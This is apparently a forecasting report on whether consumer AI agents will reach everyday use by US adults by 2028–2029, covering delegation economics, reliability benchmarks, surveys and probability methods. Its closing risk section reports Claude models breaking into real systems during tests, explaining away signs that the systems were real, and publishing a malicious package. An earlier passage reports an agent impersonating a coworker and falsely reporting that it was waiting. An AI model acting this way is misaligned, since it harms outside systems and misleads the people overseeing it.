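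A reasonable starting estimate is about a 15% chance that a product like this reaches the standard within four years, which is close to the rate for all twelve products after allowing for forgotten failures. Anything from 10% to 30% would be defensible. The products that improved quickly support a higher estimate, but they were chosen partly with hindsight. There is also a case for a lower estimate because some products that carry out tasks failed, though these failures are too few to justify going much below 10%.

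## Whether handing over a task is worth it to the user

The record of past products suggests a starting probability, but it doesn't explain why someone who tries an agent would use it again. The most obvious reason is that handing over a task saved them more trouble than it caused. A simple calculation shows when that happens and which obstacles better models could remove.

### The user's calculation

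Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, and an agent gets it right with probability p. Instructing the agent and checking its work take s minutes. If the agent fails, the user has to do the task by hand after all, and putting the failure right costs another L minutes. The expected saving is

pT − s − (1 − p)L.

L can include lost money if the user puts a price on their time. At $30 an hour, losing $300 on a ticket for the wrong date is the same as losing 600 minutes. Delegation breaks even when the saving is zero, which happens at a reliability of p = (s + L)/(T + L).

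The table applies this to a weekly grocery order and a flight booking, using invented inputs. In the last column, the agent shows the owner the flight before paying, and the owner catches nine in ten mistakes, so only one in ten costs anything extra.

| | Grocery order | Flight, bought without asking | Flight, bought after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time by hand (T) | 25 min | 60 min | 60 min |
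| Time to instruct and check (s) | 5 min | 12 min | 20 min |
| Cost of a mistake nobody catches (L) | 10 min | 600 min | 600 min |
| Expected saving if p is 90% | 16.5 min | −18 min | 28 min |
| Break-even reliability | 43% | 93% | 67% |

An agent that is right 90% of the time is well worth using for groceries, where a mistake might mean a missing carton of milk. If the same agent books flights without asking, it wastes more time than it saves, because one booking in ten contains a mistake that takes up ten hours of the owner's time. Spending eight more minutes checking each booking turns that loss into an average saving of 28 minutes. But an owner who gets used to tapping "approve" may start doing it without reading, and if they catch only half the mistakes, the saving falls to 4 minutes.

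New users see only their own first few tasks, not the agent's average reliability. At 90% reliability, 41% of them will have at least one failure in their first five tasks, compared with 10% at 98% reliability. Some who have an early failure will give up before they find out whether the agent is useful.

### Why long tasks go wrong

Reliability depends partly on how many steps a task has. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes a twenty-step task with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%. That is enough for the grocery order, but to buy flights without approval, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.6% of the time.

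*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes more hopefully from the same arithmetic that a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible. An agent has an even chance of finishing about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 steps at 99.9%.

The arithmetic gives too low a completion rate for agents that notice and repair their mistakes. If the agent in the example fixed half of its mistakes before they did any harm, 1% of steps would do lasting damage, and it would complete 82% of twenty-step tasks. If it fixed four out of five, it would complete 92%.

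*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller model, also with illustrative numbers. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without repair, compared with about 60% if the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing the error.

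Agents often fail to repair their mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs on software, computer and science tasks in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. After a first mistake, the agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong.

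Coding agents often recovered from mistakes because their environment gave them plenty of feedback, while agents doing other computer tasks tended to notice a mistake but fail to fix it. Personal agents probably resemble the second group more, since a booking site shows no error message when an agent picks a valid but wrong date.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents recover from their own mistakes on personal-assistant tasks. The researchers replayed failed runs up to the decisive mistake, or up to 25 steps beyond it, and let the same agent continue. GPT-5.5 recovered in 22% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 24%. None of the six models recovered after 25 steps, when the mistake was no longer among the 20 screenshots the agent could see. These rates understate how often agents repair their mistakes, because the test used only failed runs.

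A long wait can also hide a mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Retrying an action that affects the outside world can make things worse. For example, an agent that books a flight but never receives the confirmation could buy a second ticket when it tries again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation repeated the action in 53% of trials.

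### What happened when novices tried agents

Whether handing over a task is worth it also depends on how easily people can instruct and check an agent. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who had never used an agent try OpenAI's Operator and Manus, another general-purpose agent. In an hour-long video call, each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers had chosen tasks they knew the agents could do.

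Most of the 31 participants completed their tasks and liked the agents. Average usability ratings ranged from 70 out of 100 for making slides with Operator to 91 for making them with Manus. But 14 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website's bot detection blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without an error message when this happened, and some participants thought they had done something wrong.

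Many of the difficulties made giving instructions take longer. People didn't know how much detail to give, and several felt that everything depended on getting the first prompt right. Many wanted to choose flights themselves, because their preferences about stops, departure times and frequent-flyer miles were hard to put into words. When Operator asked one participant to sign in to Google Slides, the participant thought it wanted them to make the slides themselves and complained that it was "throwing the job back at me".

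High ratings after an hour are weak evidence that people would still be using the agents a month later, since novelty probably raised them. Shome and colleagues also didn't compare using the agents with doing the tasks by hand, so we don't know whether the agents saved any time. Some of the problems may have gone away as agents improved.

### How much agents have improved since

Newer benchmarks test agents without a human user, so they measure reliability but not the time a user would spend instructing and checking them. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, bookings and job applications, and blocked the final request in each task so that nobody received a real order. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33% of the tasks overall and 23% of the travel tasks. Many runs reached the final confirmation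 page but never submitted it. The benchmark counts these as failures, although a user who wanted to approve the purchase anyway might not mind.

Agents score much higher on tasks that only involve looking things up. Steel.dev's leaderboard of agent benchmarks lists a top score of 97% on one such test, Online-Mind2Web. So demonstrations of agents finding information are a poor guide to how well they complete purchases.

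*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the computer of Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*, with years of emails, bank transactions and food orders. Its 184 tasks are adapted from requests by OpenClaw users. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55% of them, but only 36% of those that involved seven or more apps. GPT-5.5 completed 29%, but four months later Hu and colleagues reported 85% for the same model on the same tasks. The difference presumably comes from the harness or the grading, so it isn't a reliable measure of progress.

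*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it ran several generations of OpenAI models in one harness on 77 tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. GPT-5.5 passed 22%, GPT-5.6 Sol 43% and GPT-6.1 Sol 49%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest score, 55%. The test is strict, and most of the flaws in the best models' work were small, so an agent could fail a task and still save its user time. But the tasks end in a recommendation, plan or file rather than a purchase, and many wouldn't count as delegation under the main question.

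Some of the failures would be hard for a user to catch. In one task, a user who planned to buy a cabin and rent it to short-term guests asked for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol didn't look up whether local rules allowed such rentals, and the user could miss this omission even after checking every figure in the answer.

The product built around a model also affects reliability. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) found that a consumer agent called Fo completed 71% of a set of errands, while OpenClaw completed 42%, partly because it lacked some of the necessary tools.

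If agents now complete roughly 50% to 70% of everyday errands, they are reliable enough for the grocery order in the invented example. They are close to the break-even point for a flight the owner approves, and far below it for a flight booked without the owner's approval.

### How often suitable tasks arise

Even a reliable agent won't become an everyday habit if its owner rarely has anything to delegate. As an invented example, suppose a household orders groceries once a week, changes two appointments a month, deals with one bill or refund a month and plans four trips a year. That makes 92 tasks a year, or about 1.8 a week. Even someone who delegated all of them would use the agent on fewer than three days in most weeks. A parent of three or someone caring for an elderly relative might have several times as many tasks.

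Most of the small digital tasks people do every day are too quick to be worth delegating. One MyPCBench task is to send a colleague $100 and add a note, which takes perhaps three minutes in a banking app. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and the user loses five minutes when it fails, delegating this task saves about a minute and a half on average, provided that instructing the agent and checking its work take one minute in total. If they take three minutes, delegating loses time. Making agents quicker to instruct and check could therefore increase everyday use more than making them better at long tasks.

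Simple actions like this payment were the largest group in MyPCBench, at 35% of tasks. But OpenClaw users are unusually keen on agents, and the researchers picked the tasks partly for variety, so that share doesn't show how often ordinary households have something to delegate.

Adobe's *The agentic AI acceptance curve* (2026), a survey of 1,007 US consumers, gives a rough idea of which tasks people hand over. The most common were researching and booking travel (31%) and planning meals and ordering groceries (29%). Travel ranked first even though most people travel only a few times a year. However, the survey counted "AI tools or agents" together, so these figures could include people who only asked a chatbot for a recipe.

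### Set-up, permissions and approval

An agent saves the user time overall only once the time it saves on tasks exceeds the time spent setting it up. If set-up takes an hour, the hypothetical grocery shopper recovers that time by the fourth order. Someone who uses the agent only for four trips a year needs three trips, or about nine months, and may well have given up by then.

Some people never manage to install OpenClaw. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes a user who "failed at installing openclaw 3 times" and moved to another service. At least two of the quoted posts name that service, so some may be advertising. Installation matters much less for dots, which come with ChatGPT, but the owner still has to connect accounts and decide what the agent may do in each. In Adobe's survey, only 12% named difficult set-up as a barrier, though people who have never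 tried to set up an agent can't know how hard it is.

Most people seem to want to approve an agent's actions at first. For *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) interviewed 12 people in the UK about agents that would manage their home energy. All of them initially preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, though some expected to let it do more as they came to trust it.

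That trust may not match how well the agent performs. Fell's participants helped design agents to represent them, and most thought the agents represented them well. But when Fell asked the participants and their agents the same questions separately, their answers matched only some of the time. Overtrust could keep people using agents in the short run, but it makes an expensive surprise more likely.

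Asking for approval too often can cancel out the benefit. If an agent interrupts its owner six times for a minute each, the approvals use up about a quarter of the 25 minutes that the grocery order takes by hand. The work also stops whenever the owner is asleep or in a meeting. One approval just before payment would catch most of the costly mistakes with far fewer interruptions.

### Price and usage limits

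Running an agent can cost more than the task is worth. In ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $7.51 per attempt, or about $23 per completed task, while GLM-5 cost about $2.60 per completed task. On WildClawBench, a set of 60 long agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about $0.95 per task. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so these figures don't show how fast costs are falling, but agents may not stay expensive.

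The 16.5 minutes a week saved on groceries would be worth about $36 a month at $30 an hour. That would justify a $20 subscription but not a $100 one such as ChatGPT Pro. Price matters little to people who already have dots through ChatGPT Plus, unless they reach a usage limit.

A usage limit may affect how often people use an agent more than whether they keep it. Owners worried about running out will probably save the agent for big jobs, and could then use it fewer than three days a week even if they find it very useful. Many OpenClaw users instead pay for the model by the amount they use. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* found complaints about spending that users could see only afterwards, and an unexpected bill for a failed errand is a good reason to quit.

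### Websites, phones and messaging apps

A better model doesn't help much if a website blocks agents. In ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically made 120 browser actions in a failed run and 64 in a successful one, and many failed runs kept retrying at anti-bot checks. Blocked tasks therefore waste time and money as well as failing.

The benchmark left out tasks that needed a code sent to a phone or a government ID, so real errands may be harder in that respect. But it also used a fresh browser profile for each run, which websites may be more likely to flag as suspicious than the owner's usual browser.

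If large stores such as Amazon block agents, users could be unable to hand over some of their most common tasks. Smaller stores have more reason to let agents in if that brings them customers. The outcome depends on courts and business deals as well as technology.

Phones and messaging apps can make delegation quicker. Someone with an agent in WhatsApp can send it an instruction and approve the result in the same conversation. This could make many three-minute tasks worth handing over. A phone maker could go further by letting its agent work in apps where the owner is already signed in, although app companies can refuse, as several did with ByteDance's Doubao phone.

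Convenient access wasn't enough to make ChatGPT Agent succeed, however. Building an agent into a product people use probably helps most when the agent is already reliable and people know what to ask it for.

### Why people cut back

The nearest evidence on why people stop using agents covers generative AI in general. In May 2026, PYMNTS Intelligence's *From First Prompt to Daily Habit* (2026) surveyed 2,226 US adults. Among those who had reduced their personal use, 42% preferred to do the tasks themselves, 33% had found the tools less useful than expected, 23% cited poor results and 19% cited privacy or security, with some giving more than one reason. PYMNTS describes this group as small but doesn't give its size, so the percentages could be quite imprecise.

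Better models would improve poor results and probably reduce some of the disappointment. It is less clear that they would win back people who prefer to do things themselves. Some of these people may enjoy planning a trip or choosing their own food. Others may have found that explaining the task took longer than doing it, and they could return if agents became easier to instruct.

Privacy was a much more common answer in Adobe's survey about barriers to using agents, where 53% named it, 52% named accuracy and 34% named lack of control. This may be because privacy worries more often stop people from starting than make them quit. But agents need access to more personal data than chatbots do, so privacy could become a more common reason for quitting. Adobe sells AI agents to marketing departments but has no obvious reason to exaggerate these barriers.

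The reasons people gave PYMNTS for using AI more are encouraging for agents. Among those whose personal use had grown, 55% said it saved time and 49% said it gave better results. New features and model releases were the least common reasons. This suggests an upgrade will keep users only if they notice the difference in their own tasks.

### Better models, or too few tasks

One view is that most of these obstacles are temporary. The pass rate on EverydayBench more than doubled between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. As agents become more reliable, owners can spend less time checking them, and an agent that remembers its owner's preferences needs shorter instructions. Agents could also take on tasks that most people currently skip, such as spending half an hour claiming back $10.

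The opposing view is that most households have too few tasks worth delegating, however good the model is. Many of the tasks people skip, such as watching for price drops, can be assigned once and left running. Such a task counts under the main question only on the day the owner assigns it, so an agent could do more for its owner every year without the owner becoming an everyday user.

The argument that better models will make agents last is stronger on whether people will keep them at all, because reliability is improving quickly and agents are already good enough for some tasks where mistakes do little harm. On how often people will use agents, the argument that they have too few suitable tasks seems stronger, since none of these studies shows that ordinary households have suitable errands on three days a week. Many people could keep an agent for years and use it only one day a week, so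 the companion question, which requires just that, is considerably more likely to resolve Yes than the main question.

A diary study could estimate how many adults have long enough errands, often enough, for everyday use of an agent. Researchers could ask a random sample of adults to record every digital errand and how long it took for a month. If fewer than 20% had an errand of ten minutes or more on at least three days a week, everyday use could reach 20% of adults only if agents made shorter tasks worth delegating or gave people new tasks to delegate.

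## Combining the evidence into a probability

The main question is whether at least 20% of US adults will be everyday users of agents in both late 2028 and late 2029. The record of past products suggests a probability of about 15%, but it contains little information about agents themselves. A forecaster can build a second estimate from how many people will be offered an agent, try it, keep it and use it often. The two estimates are prone to different errors, so it makes sense to calculate both before settling on a number.

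### Four inputs

Suppose that by late 2028 companies have offered an agent to 80% of adults, 50% of those adults have tried one, 35% of those who tried one still use one, and 50% of those who still use one do so on three or more days a week. These inputs are illustrative and cover all agents together. Everyday users would then make up 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.5 = 7% of adults.

"Offered" here means the agent comes at no extra cost in a product the person already uses. In November 2026, 75% of US adults had used generative AI, according to a technology trade association's announcement, *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026). An input of 80% therefore assumes companies will offer agents to nearly everyone who uses AI, including people who don't pay. Dots still require a paid plan, but Muse is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions.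 Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) quotes Sam Altman telling reporters to expect a mass-market product from OpenAI "someday".

If half of the people offered an agent try it, 40% of all adults will have tried one. In the survey that Rijo describes, 18% of adults thought agents were a good idea and another 41% were unsure. To reach 40%, all of the first group and just over half of the second would have to try one.

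The 35% for retention lies between the estimated one-year retention of desktop users for Gemini (25%) and ChatGPT (50%), but it is much more optimistic than ChatGPT Agent's record. The March Ipsos survey implies that between 16% and 65% of past-week AI users used AI on at least three days. The 50% for frequency is generous for agents if most households have few errands worth delegating.

The table gives each input a range and shows what happens to the 7% when that input alone moves to either end.

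| Input | Low | Central | High | Everyday users at low end | Everyday users at high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered an agent | 60% | 80% | 95% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| Try it | 25% | 50% | 75% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Keep it | 15% | 35% | 60% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Use it on 3 or more days a week | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2.8% | 9.8% |

Retention changes the result most, by nine percentage points. Frequency comes second when ranked by the ratio of the high result to the low one. The share of people offered an agent matters least, although it gets most of the news coverage. No single input can bring everyday use to 20%, and even if trial and retention both reached their high ends, the result would be 18%.

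### From a share to a probability

This 7% is a share of adults and the 15% from past products is the probability that a share will reach 20%, so they shouldn't be averaged. Before combining them, the forecaster has to work out how likely the four inputs are to multiply to 20% or more.

Logarithms make this easier because they turn the product into a sum. Suppose that each input has an 80% chance of falling within its range and that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The standard deviation of each logarithm is then ln(high/low)/2.56, which gives 0.18, 0.43, 0.54 and 0.49 for the four inputs. If the inputs vary independently, the squares of these numbers add up to 0.75, so the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is √0.75 = 0.87. On the log scale, the threshold is ln(20/7) = 1.05 above the central estimate, or about 1.2 standard deviations. The chance of exceeding it is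 11%.

This shortcut has two flaws with opposite effects. It makes the estimate too high by giving some weight to impossible inputs, such as more than 100% of people trying an agent. It also treats the inputs as independent, which makes the estimate too low because a much better agent would probably raise trial, retention and frequency together.

Because a survey will settle the question, mistaken answers also affect the probability. If 80% of everyday users report being everyday users and 5% of other people wrongly report the same, a true share of 20% produces a survey result of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%, because the two kinds of error cancel. If 10% of other people answer wrongly, a true share of only 14% produces the same result, and the chance of a Yes resolution rises from 11% to 20%. A badly worded survey could therefore raise that chance about as much as a real improvement in agents.

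The share must reach 20% again in late 2029. A share that has climbed that high will usually still be rising, so an 85% chance of reaching 20% again seems fair. This lowers the estimate from 11% to about 10%.

### Weighing the two estimates

The estimate from past products is 15%, and the estimate from the four inputs is 10%. Neither is clearly more reliable, so they get equal weight, which gives an average of about 12%. The past products reflect every kind of obstacle, including ones nobody would think to list, but there are only twelve of them, and none is very similar to a modern agent. The four inputs concern agents directly, but they are guesses, and their errors compound when the inputs are combined.

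The weights make little difference, since every weighting gives a probability between 10% and 15%. The choice of past products matters far more. A forecaster who used only the general-purpose products that improved quickly would start from 50%, and equal weights would then give 30%.

The two estimates share some evidence, so their closeness is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. For example, chatbots are one of the twelve products, and their retention also informed the third input. The diffusion curves provide a partial check. With average parameters, they projected that everyday use would grow to between 4% and 11% of adults by late 2028, which is consistent with a central estimate of 7%.

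### How earlier forecasts about agents turned out

The 12% estimate is based on the assumption that agents will keep improving at roughly the pace of recent years. Some forecasters expect much faster progress, and the accuracy of earlier predictions about agents can help readers judge how much weight to give those forecasts.

Altman wrote in January 2025 that the year "may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. That same month, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called agents "the new digital workforce" and said they would create a multitrillion-dollar industry (Fortune, 2025). Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, expected ChatGPT to start doing things in the real world in 2025, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Newport looked back on Altman's and Weil's forecasts a year later in *Why Didn't AI "Join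 the Workforce" in 2025?*

That July, OpenAI released an agent that could work through a booking site, so Weil was right about what the software could attempt. But most of the agent's users left within months, and The Information judged that Altman, like many other AI leaders, had been too optimistic. Altman's forecast looks better with an extra year, since use of Codex and ChatGPT Work grew quickly in 2026. Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. That measures the volume of text, and a company's products may have changed much less.

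None of these three forecasts included a probability, and Huang's had no date. The phrase "may see" is compatible with almost any outcome. All three men also ran companies that would profit if people believed them.

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) did better on consumer agents. It predicted that by the middle of 2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito and would ask before paying. It also predicted that these agents would "struggle to get widespread usage", while specialized coding agents would begin to change their professions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) marked the predictions about both kinds of agent as broadly correct. They were grading their own work, but ChatGPT Agent's reported losses support their grade for consumer agents. Still, most heavily publicized products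 fail to become everyday habits, so this was a fairly safe prediction.

The scenario's other predictions had mixed results. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The best score on a well-known coding test was 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Forecasters in a separate survey also overestimated scores on the coding test and underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. Applying one discount to every optimistic forecast about AI would therefore be wrong, because capabilities, revenue and household use can each move at a different speed.

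### Allowing for much faster progress

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has since become much more confident that very powerful AI is close. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow its development. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself.

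These forecasts have moved a lot within a year. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and co-authors had pushed their forecast for autonomous coding back from 2027 to the early 2030s. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The large revision came less than three months later, after a speed-up to which even their most aggressive model had assigned a probability of less than 4%.

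Good forecasters should revise their forecasts when surprising evidence arrives, but the size of these revisions is a reason not to treat the latest forecast as settled. The next revision could go in either direction, since the most recent surprise was faster progress than expected.

Even if such AI arrives before 2028, it may not reach households in time. A company could keep its best model for its own research, charge too much for it or delay the release for safety reasons. People would also need time to form habits before the first deciding survey in the autumn of 2028. The midpoint of the group's range for the chance that such AI arrives before 2028 is 50%. If such a model then had a 40% chance of reaching ordinary users early enough, the chance of both would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

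If agents made few mistakes, more people would try them and keep them. Raising the illustrative inputs to 90% offered, 65% trying and 50% keeping, while leaving frequency at 50%, gives a central share of 15%. With the same uncertainty and the same allowance for 2029 as before, the probability of Yes is about 30%. It isn't higher because people would still need a reason to use even a perfect agent on three days a week.

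The overall forecast is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 30% = 16%, but the inputs are too rough for that much precision, so it is better stated as **about 15%**. A forecaster who assumed that the new models would always reach households in time would use 50% instead of 20% and get 21%. Accepting the capability forecasts in full therefore raises the probability, but No remains much more likely than Yes.

The same four-stage method gives higher probabilities for the companion questions, even without an allowance for very rapid progress. If 80% of the people who keep an agent use it in a given week, weekly users would make up 11% of adults, just above the 10% threshold, so the probability of Yes is about 50%. If a third of those who keep an agent let it buy something or send a message without approval at least once a month, they would make up 4.7% of adults, slightly below the 5% threshold, and the probability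 would be about 40%. The 80% and one-third figures are illustrative.

### What an optimist and a skeptic would change

A reasonable optimist could give more weight to smartphones and chatbots, which would raise the base rate to 30%. They could also expect agents to keep half of the people who try them, as ChatGPT's website reportedly has. The growth of Codex and ChatGPT Work supports this case. *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍* noted in July that many more of ChatGPT's users could still be converted to agents. OpenAI also said in June that the number of knowledge workers using Codex was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

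A reasonable skeptic would reply that these are mostly people at work, and that the main question excludes paid work. The skeptic's strongest objection is that people may not have errands for an agent often enough. If only a quarter of those who keep one have errands for it on three or more days a week, the central share halves to 3.5%, and better models do little to change that. A skeptic might also lower the base rate to 10% to account for forgotten failed products.

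| | Skeptic | Central | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate from past products | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Share who keep an agent | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Share of those who use it on 3 or more days | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Resulting share of adults | 3.5% | 7% | 10% |
| Probability of Yes from the four inputs | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Average with the base rate | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| Chance that much more powerful AI reaches households in time | 10% | 20% | 50% |
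| Probability of Yes if it does | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Final probability | 6% | 16% | 32% |

A range of 6% to 32% is wide, but it rules out some common views. Anyone who is sure that agents will be everywhere by 2028 has to believe that nearly every input will be close to the top of its range. An estimate of 1% requires confidence that there will be no surprises, even though forecasters in this field were surprised just last month.

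Wham reports that 30% of adults now use generative AI every day. For the main question to resolve Yes, agents would need two-thirds as many everyday users within two years as generative AI has now. Chatbot use grew comparably, so the optimist's 32% isn't unreasonable.

### What to watch in 2027

A forecast should change as evidence arrives, and it is easier to decide how much before seeing the evidence. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one answer. It is the probability of the observation if the question resolves Yes, divided by its probability if the question resolves No. An observation with a ratio of 1 should not change the forecast. The jump in dots users after the December release has a ratio close to 1, because it would happen either way.

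The probabilities below are rough judgments. The last column gives the ratio to use if the event has not happened by December 2027.

| Observation by December 2027 | Chance if Yes | Chance if No | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probability-sample survey finds that at least 8% of adults are everyday users | 70% | 14% | 5 | 0.35 |
| A company publishes figures showing that at least 35% of a consumer agent's new users are still active after six months | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.8 |
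| At least 35% of adults use AI of any kind on five or more days a week | 75% | 45% | 1.7 | 0.45 |
| OpenAI offers dots to people who don't pay | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Amazon lets outside agents complete purchases | 45% | 30% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| A company announces 100 million weekly users of its agents but no retention figures | 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| A large company withdraws a consumer agent for at least a month after a security failure | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 1.1 |

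The survey result would be the most useful, because it would measure almost the same thing as the main question, but a year earlier. No pollster seems to ask the question in quite this form yet. The monthly tracker that Epoch AI started with Ipsos in October 2026, which will repeat the same core questions, is the natural place for it. The first wave had about 2,000 respondents. If later waves are the same size, the standard error on a share of 8% will be 0.6 percentage points for one wave and 0.35 for the average of three.

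The forecaster updates the probability by converting it to odds, multiplying by the likelihood ratio and converting back. A probability of 15% corresponds to odds of 0.15/0.85 = 0.176. If the survey result is at least 8%, the new odds are 0.176 × 5 = 0.88, and the new probability is 0.88/1.88 = 47%. If the result is less than 8%, the new odds are 0.176 × 0.35 = 0.062, and the new probability is 0.062/1.062 = 6%.

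The updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, should average to the original forecast. According to the table, the chance of a result of 8% or more is 0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × 14% = 22%. The weighted average is 0.22 × 47% + 0.78 × 6% = 15%, which matches the original forecast. If a forecaster expects their probability to rise whatever the survey finds, they should raise it now.

In practice 7.9% and 8.1% are almost the same result, so they should lead to almost the same update. A forecaster could avoid the sharp cutoff by estimating how likely each exact result would be if the answer were Yes and if it were No.

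Multiplying all the ratios together can count the same evidence twice. If OpenAI makes dots free and the survey then finds 8%, multiplying 5 by 1.6 would raise the probability to 59%, but the free release may be the reason the survey result was so high. After a good survey result, news about prices and partnerships should move the forecast very little.

### Scoring the forecast

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question, it is (q − o)², where q is the stated probability of Yes and o is 1 if the answer is Yes and 0 if No. Lower scores are better. A 15% forecast scores 0.02 if the main question resolves No and 0.72 if it resolves Yes. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

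The score rewards honesty. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when q equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 15% but reports 5% to look bold worsens their expected score by 0.01.

The score also shows how much information vague forecasts leave out. If we judge that agents did not materially change companies' output in 2025, Altman's forecast scores 0.64 if his "may" meant 80% and 0.09 if it meant 30%. Readers in January 2025 could not have known which he meant.

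One question can't show who forecasts well. Suppose the true probability is 15%, and the skeptic says 6% and the optimist 32%. The skeptic's forecast is closer, but their expected scores differ by only 0.02, far less than the difference luck can make on a single question. The gap between their average scores would reach twice its standard error only after more than 300 independent questions of this kind.

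Forecasters can get feedback sooner by also scoring the seven observations in the table, all of which can be checked by the end of 2027. Together with the 15% forecast, the table implies a 22% chance of the survey result, about 55% for free dots and about 19% for a withdrawn agent. The observations are related, so they provide less evidence than seven separate questions would. But a forecaster who does badly on most of them will know, a year before the first deciding survey, to reconsider their 2028 forecast.

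## What the forecast implies for the timing of agent-related risks

Most risks from agents can't wait until the 2030s, even if the chance that agents will become an everyday habit for a fifth of US adults is only 15%. These risks don't depend on how many people use an agent on three or more days a week. One determined criminal or one badly run test is enough to cause some of them, and others grow with the number of agents that can access a mailbox, including agents their owners have forgotten about.

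### Sorting risks by how they depend on adoption

| Type of risk | What it depends on | Examples | Can it arrive if agents never become an everyday habit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-user risks | A handful of capable users, or a single developer | Deliberate misuse, failures during a company's own tests | Yes, and it already has |
| Exposure risks | The number of agents, and what each can reach and do | Hijacked agents, fraud, leaked data | Yes, on a smaller scale |
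| Crowd risks | Many agents acting in the same place at the same time | Jammed booking lines, sudden withdrawals from a bank | Yes, in particular places |
| Habit risks | People delegating the same tasks for years | Loss of skill, dependence on one provider | Only for some people and tasks |

The same crime can belong to more than one type of risk. Fraud is a few-user risk when the fraudster uses their own agent to write to victims, because the number of other people with agents makes no difference. It is an exposure risk when the fraudster hijacks other people's agents, since more agents mean more targets.

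### Risks that don't wait for consumers

Misuse began well before agents were widely used by the public. According to Stein, attackers exploited agents' code-running tools for cyber espionage in 2025, when few households had any agent.

Agents can fail during testing even if they have no customers. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected. In the most serious case, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

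Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they often kept pursuing the task even when that could do harm. In a simulated version of one test, the model behind the most serious incident took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how closely the simulation reflects real behavior. If the improvement is real, this kind of risk depends on how companies train and test each new model, and hardly at all on how many people own an agent.

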